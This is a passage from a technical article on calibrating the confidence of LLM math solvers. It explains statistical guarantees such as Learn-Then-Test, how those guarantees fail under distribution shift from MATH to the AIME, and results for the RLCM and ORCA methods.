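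The argument holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor. With a poor scorer, the threshold still accepts only 5 percent of wrong answers, but it also rejects most of the right ones.

This guarantee limits the system to accepting 5 percent of wrong answers, but it doesn't limit the error rate among accepted answers. If only the share of right answers changes, new wrong answers are still exchangeable with old ones and the 5 percent limit holds. But if the threshold also accepts 90 percent of right answers, the error rate among accepted answers is 1.4 percent when 80 percent of all answers are right and 33 percent when only 10 percent are. If wrong answers to hard problems also look more convincing, exchangeability fails and the 5 percent limit no longer holds.

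Other methods directly control the error rate among accepted answers. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these, Learn-Then-Test, to decide when a solver can stop reasoning. For each possible threshold, the method uses labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and it keeps only the thresholds for which it rejects that hypothesis.

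Suppose the goal is 95 percent confidence that the error rate above a threshold is at most 5 percent. The threshold is chosen in advance, and 100 labelled answers score above it. It passes if at most one of those answers is wrong, because a true error rate of 5 percent would produce so few errors only 3.7 percent of the time. Two errors are too many, because the same error rate would produce two or fewer 12 percent of the time. Testing many thresholds requires additional precautions.

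The guarantee applies to new problems from the same source as the labelled ones. If a developer sets the threshold on MATH and uses it on the AIME, the error rate can rise as it did in the example of 5 and 67 percent. The method can't detect this because it uses only the labelled MATH problems. The guarantee is also an average over all problems. If 5 percent of the labelled problems are at olympiad level, a 5 percent limit on errors can be met even if every olympiad answer is wrong.

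Collecting labels from the new source restores the guarantee, but hard contests have few problems to label. Even if a system answered all 30 questions from one year's AIME correctly, a developer could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate on such questions was below about 10 percent.

*Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) instead adapts the calibration at test time. Its method, ORCA, saved 67.0 percent of the reasoning computation on MATH500, which served as an out-of-domain test, compared with 24.8 percent for fixed calibration. These savings don't measure reliability, because a rule that always stopped at the first answer would save even more. MATH500 is also among the easier competition sets, so the result doesn't show that ORCA would control errors on the AIME.

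### Training the solver for better confidence

The confidence signal can also be improved while the solver is still in training. Wang and colleagues' method, RLCM, starts from R1-Qwen-7B and attaches a small success probe to it. During reinforcement learning, they interrupt the solver's reasoning at several points and make it answer several times from each. The share of right answers is the training label for the probe. The solver's reward is

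$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\left(\bar C_{+}-\bar C_{-}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. $\bar C_+$ is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the answers were right, and $\bar C_-$ is its average at the other points. The solver therefore gains by making its promising and unpromising states easier for the probe to tell apart. The second term depends only on a difference, so it doesn't fix the level of the confidence. The probe learns the level from its own cross-entropy loss.

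Wang and colleagues compare RLCM with the original solver and with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. They trained all the probes on mathematics. The table shows accuracy, followed by the probe's average confidence, which is derived from the reported calibration errors and the share of those errors due to overconfidence.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
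|---|---|---|---|
| Original solver | 87%, 73% | 29%, 45% | 33%, 51% |
| GRPO | 89%, 69% | 37%, 57% | 38%, 26% |
| RLCM | 89%, 76% | 36%, 48% | 39%, 44% |

All three probes are underconfident on MATH500 and overconfident on the AIME. From MATH500 to the AIME, RLCM's accuracy falls by 53 points but its confidence falls by only 28, so a single confidence threshold would be too strict on MATH500 and too lenient on the AIME. The original solver's confidence falls by 29 points. GRPO made the problem worse by reducing that fall to 12 points, and RLCM brought it back to 28 while keeping the gain in accuracy.

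The ECE on the 2025 AIME was 0.155 for the original solver, 0.195 for GRPO and 0.123 for RLCM. Comparing confidence at several points seems to matter more than the exact form of the reward. When Wang and colleagues instead rewarded a low Brier score, the ECE was 0.317 if they applied the reward only at the end of the reasoning and 0.171 if they applied it throughout.

On the code benchmark LiveCodeBench, whether a probe was overconfident or underconfident depended on its solver's training. The original solver's probe was overconfident by 18 points, the GRPO solver's was underconfident by 12, and the RLCM solver's was overconfident by 5. The RLCM solver's probe also had the lowest ECE, at 0.051.

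Wang and colleagues also used the confidence to stop reasoning early on problems from the easier AMC. They used Learn-Then-Test to set two thresholds: the solver gives up when confidence stays below the lower one and accepts its answer when confidence rises above the upper one. Both GRPO and RLCM kept errors within the target, but GRPO's thresholds were so conservative that the solver kept reasoning long after it could have stopped. RLCM's actual accuracy stayed closer to the target, and it used fewer tokens. This experiment tests efficiency when the guarantee holds, and a threshold carried over to the AIME would still be affected by the overconfidence shown in the table.
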